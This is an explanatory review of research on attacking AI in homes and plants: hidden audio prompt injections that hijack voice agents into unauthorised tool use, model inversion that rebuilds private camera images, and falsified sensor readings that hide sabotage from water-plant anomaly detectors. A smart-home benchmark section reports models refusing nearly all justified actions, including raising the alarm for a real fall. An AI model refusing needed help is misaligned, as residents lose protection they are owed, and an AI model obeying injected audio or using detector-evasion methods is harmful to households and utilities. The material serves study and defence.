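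The noise had produced the chosen text every time when supplied as an audio file. When played aloud, it failed every time unless the researchers had simulated distortions while designing it. Random time shifts and added noise were not enough. Combining time shifts with random deletion of frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and using all three distortions raised it to 100%. These percentages come from ten outputs with different random seeds, not from trials in many rooms, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work in another house.

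An attack also counted as successful if the model merely wrote a phrase such as "Hey Qwen". The researchers didn't test a real wake-word detector, a smart speaker or a payment, and they acknowledge that they left out wake-word and password checks. The results are therefore still fairly far from showing that an attack could unlock a door.

Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference to the wake-phrase attack. Changing the recording's sample rate stopped the attack, as did compressing and restoring the audio with a neural network. But Sadasivan and colleagues expect an attacker who knows about these steps to include them in the optimisation, as they themselves did to overcome the distortions of the room.

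The strongest results so far come from attacks hidden in audio files. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user asks an assistant about a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, that an outside attacker has altered. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the method optimises the sound against many requests at once. It also optimises the sound to draw the model's attention away from the user's words, and disguises the changes as natural reverberation.

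The altered recordings made 13 models follow hidden instructions, with average success rates of 79% to 96%. The researchers then tested three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral with recordings that had worked on open models. In this transfer attack, the recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 41% to 65% of the time. The researchers reported the flaws to both companies.

Warning the models about injected instructions hardly helped in most categories, and asking a model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that looked for unusual attention patterns inside the model caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adapted. Chen and colleagues did not test smart speakers. In a home, the most likely route for an attack may be an assistant that summarises a voice message or a podcast.

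### Speech meant for someone else

The most common mistakes require no optimisation. According to *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which describes a detector for speech addressed to a device, television dialogue that sounds like a question is the most frequent false trigger. A character who asks "what did you say?" may sound just like a user talking to the speaker. A user can also accidentally trigger the speaker by giving it a command and then saying "do it again" to someone else. When two people talk at once, the system may instead discard a genuine command.

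Device-directed speech detection is the task of distinguishing speech addressed to a device from other sounds. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for this task with help from a larger one. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was lower than that of the same small model trained alone. The reduction was 26% for requests that start with a wake word and 19% for follow-ups without one. Omitting the wake word is convenient, but it removes one of the few signs that a person is talking to the device.

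Even a perfect detector would settle only part of the problem. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, surveyed the security of agents built on audio language models, and separated the questions that such an agent has to answer. From a sound $x$ in a context $c$, the system estimates the source $\hat{s}$ and the intended listener $\hat{d}$. A policy $P$ then decides whether to allow the requested action $u$:

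$$(\hat{s}, \hat{d}) = G(x, c), \qquad \hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c)$$

The starred values use the true source and listener. A security failure occurs when the system allows an action ($\hat{a} = 1$) that the policy would have refused given the true values ($a^* = 0$).

A smart speaker can correctly recognise the words "unlock the front door" when it shouldn't unlock the door. An actor on television might say them to another character. A burglar might direct them at the device by playing a recording of the owner. A visiting child might also say them to the device. It may correctly identify the child and recognise that the command is meant for it, but it should probably still refuse, even though the same child may be allowed to turn on a lamp. Better speech recognition can't distinguish these three cases because the transcript is identical in each.

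Wang and colleagues found separate studies of fake voices, bystanders and injected instructions, but few that test the whole path from a sound to an action. They also point out that information about the speaker must stay with the words throughout the system. A program that receives only "unlock the front door" cannot apply a rule about who may give that command.

### Seventeen clips from a smart home

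In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement with cameras as well as microphones. They acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Some scenes came in pairs that differed in one important way, such as a real fall and a yoga pose. For each of 17 video clips, a system received a proposed action and had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. Carrying out the action was correct in three of the clips.

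The researchers compared a rule-based baseline with nine model configurations. These used a vision model, an audio-visual model, or several model calls whose answers the system combined:

| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) | Correct decisions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 12 |
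| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Three votes | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The models mostly avoided unwanted actions, but eight of the nine configurations carried out none of the justified actions, and the ninth carried out only one. None of the nine raised the alarm for the real fall. Transcripts made the vision model less safe, which the researchers attribute to noisy transcription.

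Fourteen of the 17 clips call for no action, so a system that always refuses is 82% accurate. The best-scoring configuration blocked everything, including the call for help. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and the researchers sensibly report wrong actions and completed actions separately.

The audio-visual model asked the user about all three justified actions instead of blocking them, but it also asked about nearly everything else. Across five runs of one version with different random seeds, its decision changed on 16 of the 17 clips. Asking is also of limited use after a fall if the user is unconscious.

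For the baseline, the researchers wrote down what a simple detector would do in each scene instead of testing a real product. Every scene contained a cue that would trigger the detector, such as a wake word or a fall-like pose, but real detectors miss some cues. The sample is also so small that one clip changes the rate of justified actions by 33 percentage points. The main vision model had 30 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards, so the best current models may do better.

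Zhang and colleagues argue for combining the two approaches, with a sensitive physical sensor to detect a fall and a model to filter out false alarms. They calculate that a perfect chooser between the baseline and the vision model would get 94% of the clips right. This is weaker support than it seems, because the baseline always acted and the vision model never did, so they were right on different clips. A perfect chooser between "always act" and "always refuse" would score 100% without any detector or model. The proposal is still sensible because a motion sensor and a camera measure different things, but nobody has yet built the combination and tested it on these clips.

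### How cautious a speaker should be

Let $p$ be the probability that a command is genuine and permitted, $W$ the harm from acting wrongly, and $M$ the harm from failing to act when the system should. Acting is better on average when

$$(1-p)\,W < p\,M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

For a lamp, acting on a mistaken command and ignoring a real one are both trivial errors, so a threshold near 50% is fine. If wrongly unlocking the door is 99 times as bad as making the resident reach for a key, the system should be at least 99% sure before unlocking it. If missing a fall is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should call for help whenever it is more than 1% sure that someone has fallen. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single level of caution can't suit a whole house. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it is unsure will avoid unlocking the door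 by mistake, but it will also fail to call for help when it is unsure whether someone has fallen.

### What the defences cost the household

**Speaker verification** compares a voice with samples from the residents. It should reject most television speech and many visitors. It is weaker against deliberate attacks, because replayed, synthetic or converted speech can imitate a resident. The inaudible commands of 2017 also activated Siri, even though its wake phrase was meant to work only for the owner. Verification can also lock out a guest, a new carer, or a resident with a bad cold, because their voices don't match the samples. Making the check stricter rejects more strangers, but it also rejects residents more often.

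**Liveness checks** look for signs that a living person is speaking. Ning and colleagues describe systems that detect throat vibrations with radar or a throat microphone. These should block commands sent by loudspeaker or laser, but not those spoken by a live bystander. The radar adds bulk and uses power, and having to wear a throat microphone removes much of the convenience of a speaker that works from across the room. Throat checks would also exclude people who talk through a speech synthesiser.

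**Microphone filtering** blocks the signal before the software receives it. Ning and colleagues designed a small 3D-printed cover whose cavities absorb ultrasound and whose opaque resin blocks lasers. The cover also distorts part of the audible range to disrupt adversarial audio. In controlled tests on nine devices, it stopped every inaudible and adversarial attack tried within the attacks' known ranges. It needs no power or software, but the owner has to fit one that suits the device, and any change to audible sound could affect normal recognition. *SUAD* instead has the phone emit its own ultrasound to jam the attack, which blocked over 98% of attempts at 50 centimetres without disturbing normal commands. However, the phone has to keep transmitting, which uses power and might bother dogs. Neither method stops a television from triggering the speaker, because its speech is ordinary sound.

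**Confirmation** is the only one of the four defenses that can catch all three kinds of sound, and some evidence suggests it works. When Chen and colleagues tried to make one model read a calendar and email the contents to an attacker, the model often asked the user for confirmation first, and the attack's success rate fell to 59%. However, the model did this without any ordinary software requiring it to ask.

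As with Google's confirmation step, people may stop paying attention if the questions come too often. An attacker who can inject a command into a speaker by laser can probably inject "yes" as well. A spoken PIN helps only if the system limits the number of guesses, and anyone in the room can overhear the PIN. For a lock, a button on the owner's phone is safer, though the owner has to get the phone out. For a possible fall, the system should ask whether the person is all right and call for help if nobody answers.

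## Home cameras: private images rebuilt from a model's intermediate data

In model inversion, an attacker rebuilds a home camera's picture from the model's intermediate data. The attack can do harm without fooling the camera, which works as designed.

In split inference, the camera runs the first part of the model and sends those numbers, known as features, to a server outside the house. The server finishes the calculation and reports, for example, that a person is at the door. Sending the features can take less bandwidth than sending the video.

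Engineers have often treated the arrangement as private too, because the server never receives a picture. A feature is a score for some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, at one place in the image. A person can't make sense of a list of thousands of these scores.

In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) gave the first systematic account of how to rebuild private images from a model's intermediate data. They assume that the camera is trustworthy and the server does its job correctly, but that whoever controls the server wants to see inside the home. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the server still receives the data.

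### Searching for the picture

An attacker who has a copy of the camera's layers, $h$, can guess a picture, run it through them and compare the result with the features $z$ that the camera sent. He and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it over 500 to 5,000 steps to minimise

$$\lVert h(x)-z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|^2+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

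This is the general inversion formula with a total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. With $\beta=1$, the value the researchers used, one big jump adds no more to the penalty than the same change spread over several small steps in the same direction, so sharp edges can survive. The attacker needs a larger $\lambda$, and so more smoothing, when the features come from a later layer.

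For example, suppose a row of four pixels has brightness values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, and an early layer outputs the sum and difference of each pair: 1.7 and 0.1, then 0.3 and −0.1. The attacker has four equations for four unknowns and can recover the row exactly. If a later layer keeps only the two sums, the first pair could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.7. The smoothness term would then pick 0.85, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.15, which preserves the bright and dark halves but loses the detail within them. If a still later layer keeps only the difference between the sums, 1.4, the attacker learns little more than that the left side is brighter.

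Real networks discard detail in a similar way, because detecting a person doesn't require the pattern on the wallpaper. He and colleagues measured this on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs, by comparing rebuilt images with the originals using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. SSIM fell from 0.996 for images rebuilt from the first convolutional layer's output to 0.694 for the fourth and 0.163 for the sixth. They regarded anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

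An attacker without a copy of the layers can still query them. The researchers fed in their own pictures, recorded the features, and trained a second network to turn features back into pictures. This black-box attack did about as well as the white-box search, with an SSIM of 0.680 after the fourth layer. When they trained the second network on random noise instead of suitable photographs, the SSIM dropped to 0.293. The need for suitable photographs does little to protect a household, since photographs of living rooms are easy to find.

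A server operator who knows the server's half of the network can train a substitute for the camera's half, even without querying it. On CIFAR10, this method rebuilt images when the network was split after the first layer but failed when it was split after the fourth.

### Reconstruction with generative models

The 2019 results suggested that running a few more of the model's layers on the camera might be enough to protect private images. Image generators weaken that conclusion because they capture what photographs look like much better than a preference for smoothness does.

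*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that starts from noise and removes it gradually. At each step, the attack estimates the finished picture, runs the estimate through the camera's layers, and steers the generator towards a picture whose features match the stolen ones. The attack is white-box, meaning it assumes the attacker knows the weights of those layers. This is a fair assumption for many products, because developers often build on published vision networks without changing them.

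The researchers attacked three such networks using 30 images, ten each from a collection of everyday scenes (MSCOCO), one of faces (FFHQ) and one of labelled objects (ImageNet). The table gives results for one version of CLIP, a widely used vision network, measured by a form of structural similarity that compares images at several scales:

| Camera's last layer | 2019 search method | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
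| 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

DRAG's images were also closer to the originals on two other measures at layer 12. LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, was 0.19 for DRAG and 0.59 for the older method (lower is closer). When another vision model compared the images' content, DRAG scored 0.93 and the older method 0.65 (higher is closer). DRAG took about 33 minutes at this layer, and the older method took under seven.

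Some of the recovered detail comes from the generator rather than the camera. When Lei and colleagues switched to a generator trained only on bedrooms, the layer-12 score in the table fell from 0.67 to 0.40. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that many images share the same features, so their method produces a different picture each time it runs. A rebuilt face may therefore look convincing but not be the face of anyone in the house. We can't tell from the similarity scores whether a stranger could identify a resident.

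Ren, He and colleagues (2025) describe a faster attack that requires less knowledge of the model. In *What Your Features Reveal*, they trained a black-box method on 4,096 pairs of images and features, after which it could rebuild a picture in a single pass through its generator. A separate classifier correctly named the main object in 71% of images rebuilt from an early stage of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and in 37% of those rebuilt from the last stage. With only 128 training pairs, the last-stage figure was still 28%.

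The figure was 24% for YOLO11n, a small object detector that might suit a home camera. That is worrying, but much weaker than the headline results.

These reconstruction studies all used public photographs and published neural networks rather than commercial cameras. They therefore don't show how many home cameras send features in this form, or how well the attacks would work on wide-angle footage of a dim hallway.

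### When a password is enough

An attacker who guesses the password to a camera account has no reason to use inversion, because the account provides the real video, often with sound and old recordings. Inversion requires access to the model's intermediate features and produces still pictures with some invented detail.

Inversion is also unnecessary if the camera uploads ordinary video for cloud storage and an intruder on the server can open the files. It matters most for a product that keeps its video at home, or encrypts it so that only the owner can view it, but sends readable features to a server for analysis. A strong password and a second login step would stop an intruder who tries to log in to the owner's account, but not one who already has access to the server.

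The physical danger in either case comes from what somebody does with the information, since no lock or motor moves. A burglar could choose an empty house, or a violent former partner could check who is there. Finding out whether anyone is home may not require inversion, because the server already outputs "person" or "no person". A week of those outputs could show when the house is usually empty.

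Rebuilt pictures could show an attacker where the doors are, what is worth stealing and perhaps who is at home. The layout is probably easier to recover than a face. A fixed camera sees the same room in thousands of frames, so an attacker could compare many reconstructions and trust the details that keep appearing. The camera would keep working normally, so the resident would see no sign of the attack. Unlike a stolen password, the layout of a house is hard to change once it has leaked.

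Inversion could expose an unreleased product or the layout of a production line in a factory, or the passengers or route of a car, but there is little evidence for either. A later version of the 2019 paper, by He, Lee and Zhang, mentions warehouses and factories as places that use AIoT, which gives reason for concern but doesn't test the attack. Lei and colleagues rebuilt aerial photographs, so their method works on more than everyday snapshots, but Perera and colleagues leave specialised image collections to future work.

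### Protecting the features

The main options differ in how much work they leave to the camera:

| Protection | Measured effect on reconstruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole model on the camera | The server gets no features to invert | A better chip, or a smaller and perhaps less accurate model |
| Split the network later | Ren and colleagues: correctly named objects fall from 71% to 37% | The camera runs most of the network |
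| Add noise, with training that limits leakage | Ren and colleagues: 71% falls to 62% at an early layer | Accuracy drops as the noise grows; little extra computation |
| Train the network to remove private detail | Lei and colleagues: similarity falls from 0.67 to about 0.45 at layer 12 | About two percentage points of accuracy, plus retraining |

**Processing on the camera** is the only one of the four that removes this attack, provided the camera doesn't upload the features or video for some other purpose. A small detector may well fit on the camera, but a model that answers open-ended questions about a scene is much harder to fit. Li and colleagues measured a split system of this kind on real smart glasses, where the vision layers and a privacy filter took 16 seconds to process an image. Smaller images and more efficient code cut that to 9.7 seconds, while keeping about 86% of the original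 system's score for useful answers. About 11% of the answers to prying questions still contained the private detail, both before and after the speed-up. A camera plugged into the mains has more power to spare than glasses, but these results give some idea of how much computing is needed.

**Splitting later** helps less than the 2019 experiments implied. In tests by Ren et al., the share of correctly named objects was 71.3%, 71.0% and 69.8% after the first three stages of ResNet-50, and dropped sharply only after the fourth. Moving the split from the first stage to the third would therefore add a lot of computation on the camera for almost no gain in privacy. How the network was trained also matters. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found that features from a network trained to fill in missing parts of images were almost equally easy to invert at every depth. He et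 al. recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because it mixes information from the whole image. These layers usually come near the end, so the camera would have to run most of the network.

**Adding noise** means that the camera changes each feature by a random amount before sending it. This confuses the attacker and the server alike. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, proved a limit on what any attacker can then achieve:

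$$\xi \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x\mid z)}{d}\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the smallest average squared error per pixel value that an attacker can reach, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $H(x\mid z)$ is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the image given the features. Each extra bit of uncertainty per pixel value quadruples the minimum error. The limit applies to both current and future image generators.

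The limit applies to pixel error, though, and a picture with all the walls in the wrong colour would have a large error but still show who was in the room. The uncertainty is hard to calculate, so Xia and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the features form bell-shaped clusters. Adding their training method to existing defences improved resistance to inversion by 12.9% to 48.2% on average, without making the features less useful for the task.

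**Training that removes private detail** can seem more effective than it is when tested against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Lei and colleagues tested DISCO, which learns to blank out some of the features before the camera sends them. At its strongest setting, it reduced the accuracy of the CLIP network from 79.9% to 78.0% and the attack's similarity score from 0.67 to 0.08. But the blanked features had unusually small values, and when the attacker ignored them, the score rose to 0.46. On a second network, DINOv2, it rose to 0.755, compared with 0.758 without any defence. NoPeek, which trains the network to make its features less statistically dependent on the image, held the CLIP score to 0.45 with a similar loss of accuracy.

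Shuffling the features has the same weakness. Many recent vision networks cut an image into patches, and the camera can send the patches' features in random order. Leggio and colleagues trained a model to work out where each patch belonged and recovered nearly the original picture quality. They then retrained the camera's layers without the position information. With the split after the fourth layer, this held the attack's SSIM to 0.385 on one network, which was 80.9% accurate. A stricter version lowered the SSIM to 0.280, but the network's accuracy fell to 72.2%.

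Ordinary compression may be worth trying first. Perera and colleagues measured how well another model could outline the objects in their rebuilt images. The score was 65.9% without protection, 60.2% with DISCO and 37.7% with heavy JPEG compression of the features. DISCO reduced accuracy by two percentage points and compression reduced it by 0.8. The comparison covers only one network and one setting for each method, so it doesn't prove that compression is generally better, but a purpose-built defence should at least outperform compression.

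Cryptography offers stronger protection but has greater drawbacks. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data it cannot read, but He and colleagues describe it as hugely inefficient and unsuitable for some neural-network operations. Calculating inside a sealed area of the server's processor is faster but requires special hardware and careful key management.

A household can also slide a cover over the lens by hand, which works no matter what the features reveal or who has the password. A motorised cover is less reliable, because an intruder who controls the camera may be able to open it. With either kind closed, the camera can't detect a burglar or a resident who has fallen.

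## Water treatment plants: sensor readings that hide an attack from the detector

In a water treatment plant, an attacker can overflow a tank, run a pump dry or burst a pipe. The AI model in this case monitors the plant's readings and warns the operators when something looks wrong, but it usually controls none of the equipment. The attacker wants to prevent a warning while the damage happens.

### Two small plants in Singapore

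Plant owners are reluctant to share their data and even more reluctant to let researchers attack their equipment, so much of the research relies on two test plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) opened in March 2015, according to the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of iTrust, the university's cybersecurity centre. Goh, Adepu and colleagues describe it in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* as a scaled-down industrial plant that filters five gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. The other plant, Water Distribution (WADI), has reservoirs, consumer tanks, booster pumps and valves.

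Each stage of SWaT has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that reads sensors and switches pumps and valves according to fixed rules. For example, when a tank runs low, the PLC opens the inlet valve. The PLCs also send their readings to a supervisory system (SCADA), where operators can see them. The learned detector uses these reported readings, so it can receive a false water level even when the PLC has the true one.

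According to iTrust, the main SWaT dataset records 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days in which the staff launched 41 attacks. The WADI dataset covers 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. Detectors usually learn from the normal days alone because few plants have recorded many attacks.

### How the detector raises an alarm

A reconstruction detector contains a neural network that takes in recent readings and outputs what each reading should be. The network has only learned to reproduce normal behaviour, so its output tends to be further off when the plant does something unusual. If $x_i$ is one of $n$ readings and $\hat{x}_i$ is its expected value, the detector calculates

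$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

and raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

This simplified example averages the differences without squaring them. Four readings differ from their expected values by 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The mean difference is 0.3, which is above a threshold of 0.2, so the alarm sounds. The third reading is the level of a tank that an attacker is overfilling. The attacker replaces that reading with one close to the expected value, which reduces the difference to 0.1. The mean falls to 0.1 and the alarm stops, but the tank keeps filling.

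Squaring the differences increases the largest one's share of the total. In this example, the tank's share rises from 75% to 96%, so an attacker gains a lot by correcting the single worst reading.

### Concealment on WADI

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked a detector of this kind, using 82 readings from WADI and 43 from BATADAL, a simulated water network. They set the detector's threshold above 99.5% of normal training scores. On WADI, the detector also averaged its score over a minute to avoid false alarms.

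They compared three ways of hiding an attack:

- **Replay.** The attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier, normal day.
- **White-box.** The attacker has a copy of the detector. An algorithm finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best one, and repeats until the score drops below the threshold or it runs out of attempts.
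- **Black-box.** The attacker knows only that the plant uses some deep-learning detector. They record normal traffic and train their own network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. They never query the plant's detector, because a failed attempt could set off the alarm.

The researchers measured recall, which is the share of moments under attack that the detector flags. It was 0.68 on WADI before any concealment, so the detector already missed about a third of those moments. The table shows how far it fell:

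| Readings the attacker can falsify | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Those connected to one PLC | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The rows for 4 to 40 readings overstate the attacker's success because the researchers picked the most useful sensors. The last row is more realistic, since an attacker who breaks into a PLC gets only the sensors connected to it. White-box concealment still worked well under that limit, though it was weaker on BATADAL, where control of one PLC lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.34.

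The black-box attacker didn't need to use the same kind of neural network as the detector either. On BATADAL, false readings from the same attack got past detectors built on two other kinds of network. With all 43 readings falsified, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other.

The team then installed the detector at WADI and interfered with the plant's actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of these attacks, but it caught none when the team added false readings with either of the two new methods. The team simulated the tampering instead of breaking into the network and let the attacker falsify every reading, so this was mainly a test of speed. The black-box method needed about five milliseconds for each set of readings, well within the ten seconds between sets.

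### Why related readings must agree

Replaying earlier sensor readings hid attacks almost perfectly when the attacker controlled every reading. When the attacker controlled only 20, replay made detection more likely because of how a tank physically behaves.

Suppose a tank has a base of two square metres and receives 20 litres a minute, with nothing flowing out. Its level rises by 10 millimetres a minute. If an attacker replays yesterday's steady level, it contradicts the inflow meter, which still shows 20 litres a minute. If the attacker also sets the inflow reading to zero, the status of the pump feeding the tank still shows that it is running. If they falsify the pump's status as well, the tank upstream is emptying for no apparent reason. Each false reading has to be made consistent with others, and a detector trained on the whole plant has learned many of these relationships.

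A partial replay can make an attack easier to detect because it mixes readings from two days that don't match. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. A full replay avoids this problem because its readings all come from the same day. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings, but on WADI, replaying just four well-chosen readings lowered recall to 0.44. The white-box method works better with partial control because the attacker tests every change against the detector before sending it.

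### Concealment on SWaT

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues attacked a detector for SWaT that predicts the next reading from earlier ones. This makes the attack harder in one respect, because a false reading also changes what the detector expects a moment later, so correcting one error can create another.

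The simplest attack is to run a copy of the detector and send the copy's prediction to the real detector as the sensor's next reading. The prediction error for that sensor is then zero. If other sensors still trigger the alarm, the attacker optimises the whole sequence of false readings in advance, which requires an accurate model of how the plant will behave.

| What the detector monitors | Attacks it caught (of 34) | Attacks the researchers then hid | Average number of readings falsified |
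|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flow and level sensors | 24 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors, pumps and valves | 29 | 27 | 3.74 |

In one case, falsifying a single level sensor silenced alarms on four sensors and hid an attempt to drain a tank. An attacker using replay had to falsify 10.26 readings on average when the detector monitored all 26. When the attacker could falsify only the flow and level sensors, replay hid just two attacks.

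These results assume that the attacker knows the detector exactly and can predict everything about the plant except random sensor noise. The researchers relaxed the first assumption by training a new detector with the same design and data, then testing it on the attacks they had hidden from the original. With the smaller set of sensors, 18 of 23 attacks stayed hidden, but with the larger set only 15 of 27 did. Keeping the exact weights secret would therefore have exposed nearly half of the attacks with the larger set, even if the attacker knew how the detector was built.

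### Whether newer detectors have fixed this

Ordinary accuracy has improved surprisingly little. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. Zizzo and colleagues' detector scored 0.856 on SWaT in 2020. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (November 2026) reports 0.873 for the best of ten detectors. The two papers use differently prepared data, so the comparison is rough, and neither score covers readings falsified to fool the model.

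Many newer detectors represent the plant as a graph, with lines between sensors that affect one another. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, tested two of them, GDN and TopoGDN. Their attacker can't change the readings of the sensor being checked but can change those of five others, each by at most a tenth of that sensor's range. The attacker knows the graph and trains a stand-in model by querying the real detector.

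| Detector and plant | F1, no attack | F1, five random sensors changed | F1, five chosen sensors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Guarding the most important sensor is clearly not enough if the detector judges it partly by its neighbours' readings. The figures don't measure how often an attacker could hide real damage, because F1 also falls when the attack causes false alarms. Changing any five sensors caused much of GDN's drop on WADI, although the random changes could be larger than the chosen ones. Erba and colleagues would also question the queries, which they ruled out as too likely to raise an alarm.

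Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, offer a way to find such weaknesses before an attacker does. They consider a second model that relies on the same sensors, for example to judge whether a cooler is failing. For a small change $b$ to the readings an attacker controls, let $Jb$ be the detector's response and $u^\top b$ the harmful shift in the second model's output. In simplified form, their measure is

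$$\Gamma = \min_{u^\top b\,=\,1} \lVert Jb \rVert$$

$\Gamma$ is the least evidence an attacker must reveal to cause one unit of harm. Suppose the detector responds fully to changes in one reading but only 1% as strongly to changes in another. A decision that depends on the first reading has $\Gamma=1$, and one that depends on the second has $\Gamma=0.01$. If $\Gamma$ is zero, the detector has a blind spot, where an attacker can cause harm without revealing any evidence.

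On a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, their detector flagged 82.8% of random faults in a single channel, but it had a blind spot in 64.7% of the cases they examined. Each case paired a decision with one to four channels under the attacker's control. The 64.7% figure overstates the weakness, because it describes very small changes, and about half of the attacks the researchers designed with this measure still set off the alarm. A version of the detector that checked all 85 features instead of eight combinations of them had no blind spots. GDN and TranAD, another recent detector, also had none, but for each the researchers still found at least 24 vulnerable combinations of sensors and decisions out of 128.

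The weakness has therefore persisted in newer designs, though nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 attacks on the highest-scoring detectors of 2026. Until someone does, a good score on ordinary tests is little reassurance that a detector would resist them. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested a different threat by mixing attack recordings into the supposedly normal training data of 11 SWaT detectors. Again, the detectors' scores on clean data didn't predict which ones would keep performing well.

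### What evasion adds for an attacker who is already inside

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that both 2020 studies assume an attacker who can already rewrite the values that plant equipment reports. Such an attacker can probably also switch the pumps on and off, so fooling the detector may seem to add little.

Such access may be easier to get than it sounds. Erba and colleagues explain that plants contain decades-old devices that don't support authentication or encryption, so anyone on the local network may be able to read traffic, send commands and fake readings. Evasion mainly gives the attacker more time. If the tank described earlier has 600 millimetres to spare, it overflows after an hour. An operator who gets an alarm in the first few minutes can close the valve, but without the alarm, the operator may not notice until water is on the floor. Concealment matters much less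 for a pipe that bursts within seconds, because nobody could respond in time even with an alarm.

An attacker who controls every sensor reading has little need for adversarial machine learning, because replaying recorded readings worked at least as well and requires no knowledge of the detector. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, also sent false readings to hide what it was doing. The newer methods are mostly useful to an intruder with partial access, such as control of one pumping station in a network that stretches for kilometres. That threat is believable, but narrower than the recall figures suggest.

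The attacker also has to keep the PLC acting harmfully while the detector receives readings that look normal. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an attack on water distribution that used two false values for this reason, one for the PLC and one for the detector. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker had to send both the same data. Even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour, that attacker found no effective way to hide. This suggests that feeding the detector from the same signal as the PLC, instead of from a later report, would be a fairly cheap precaution.

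A cruder attack is to break into the computer that runs the detector and falsify its data there, or perhaps just switch the detector off.

### Which defences stop the water

A detector helps only if someone acts on its warning in time. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but false alarms would then stop the plant too. In the live WADI test, the detector raised two false alarms during seven hours of normal operation, each lasting ten minutes. With automatic shutdown, attackers could also stop the water supply by causing a false alarm.

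| Defence | Effect on an overflow | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | Reveals it | Falsify a few well-chosen readings |
| Check based on a physical law | Reveals it | Falsify every reading in the equation, or stay within its tolerance |
| Separately wired level sensor | Reveals it, unless it also operates a shut-off | Tamper with a second system |
| Software limit in the PLC | Stops it if the PLC and its level reading are sound | Falsify that reading or reprogram the PLC |
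| Hard-wired shut-off | Stops it | Tamper with the switch itself |

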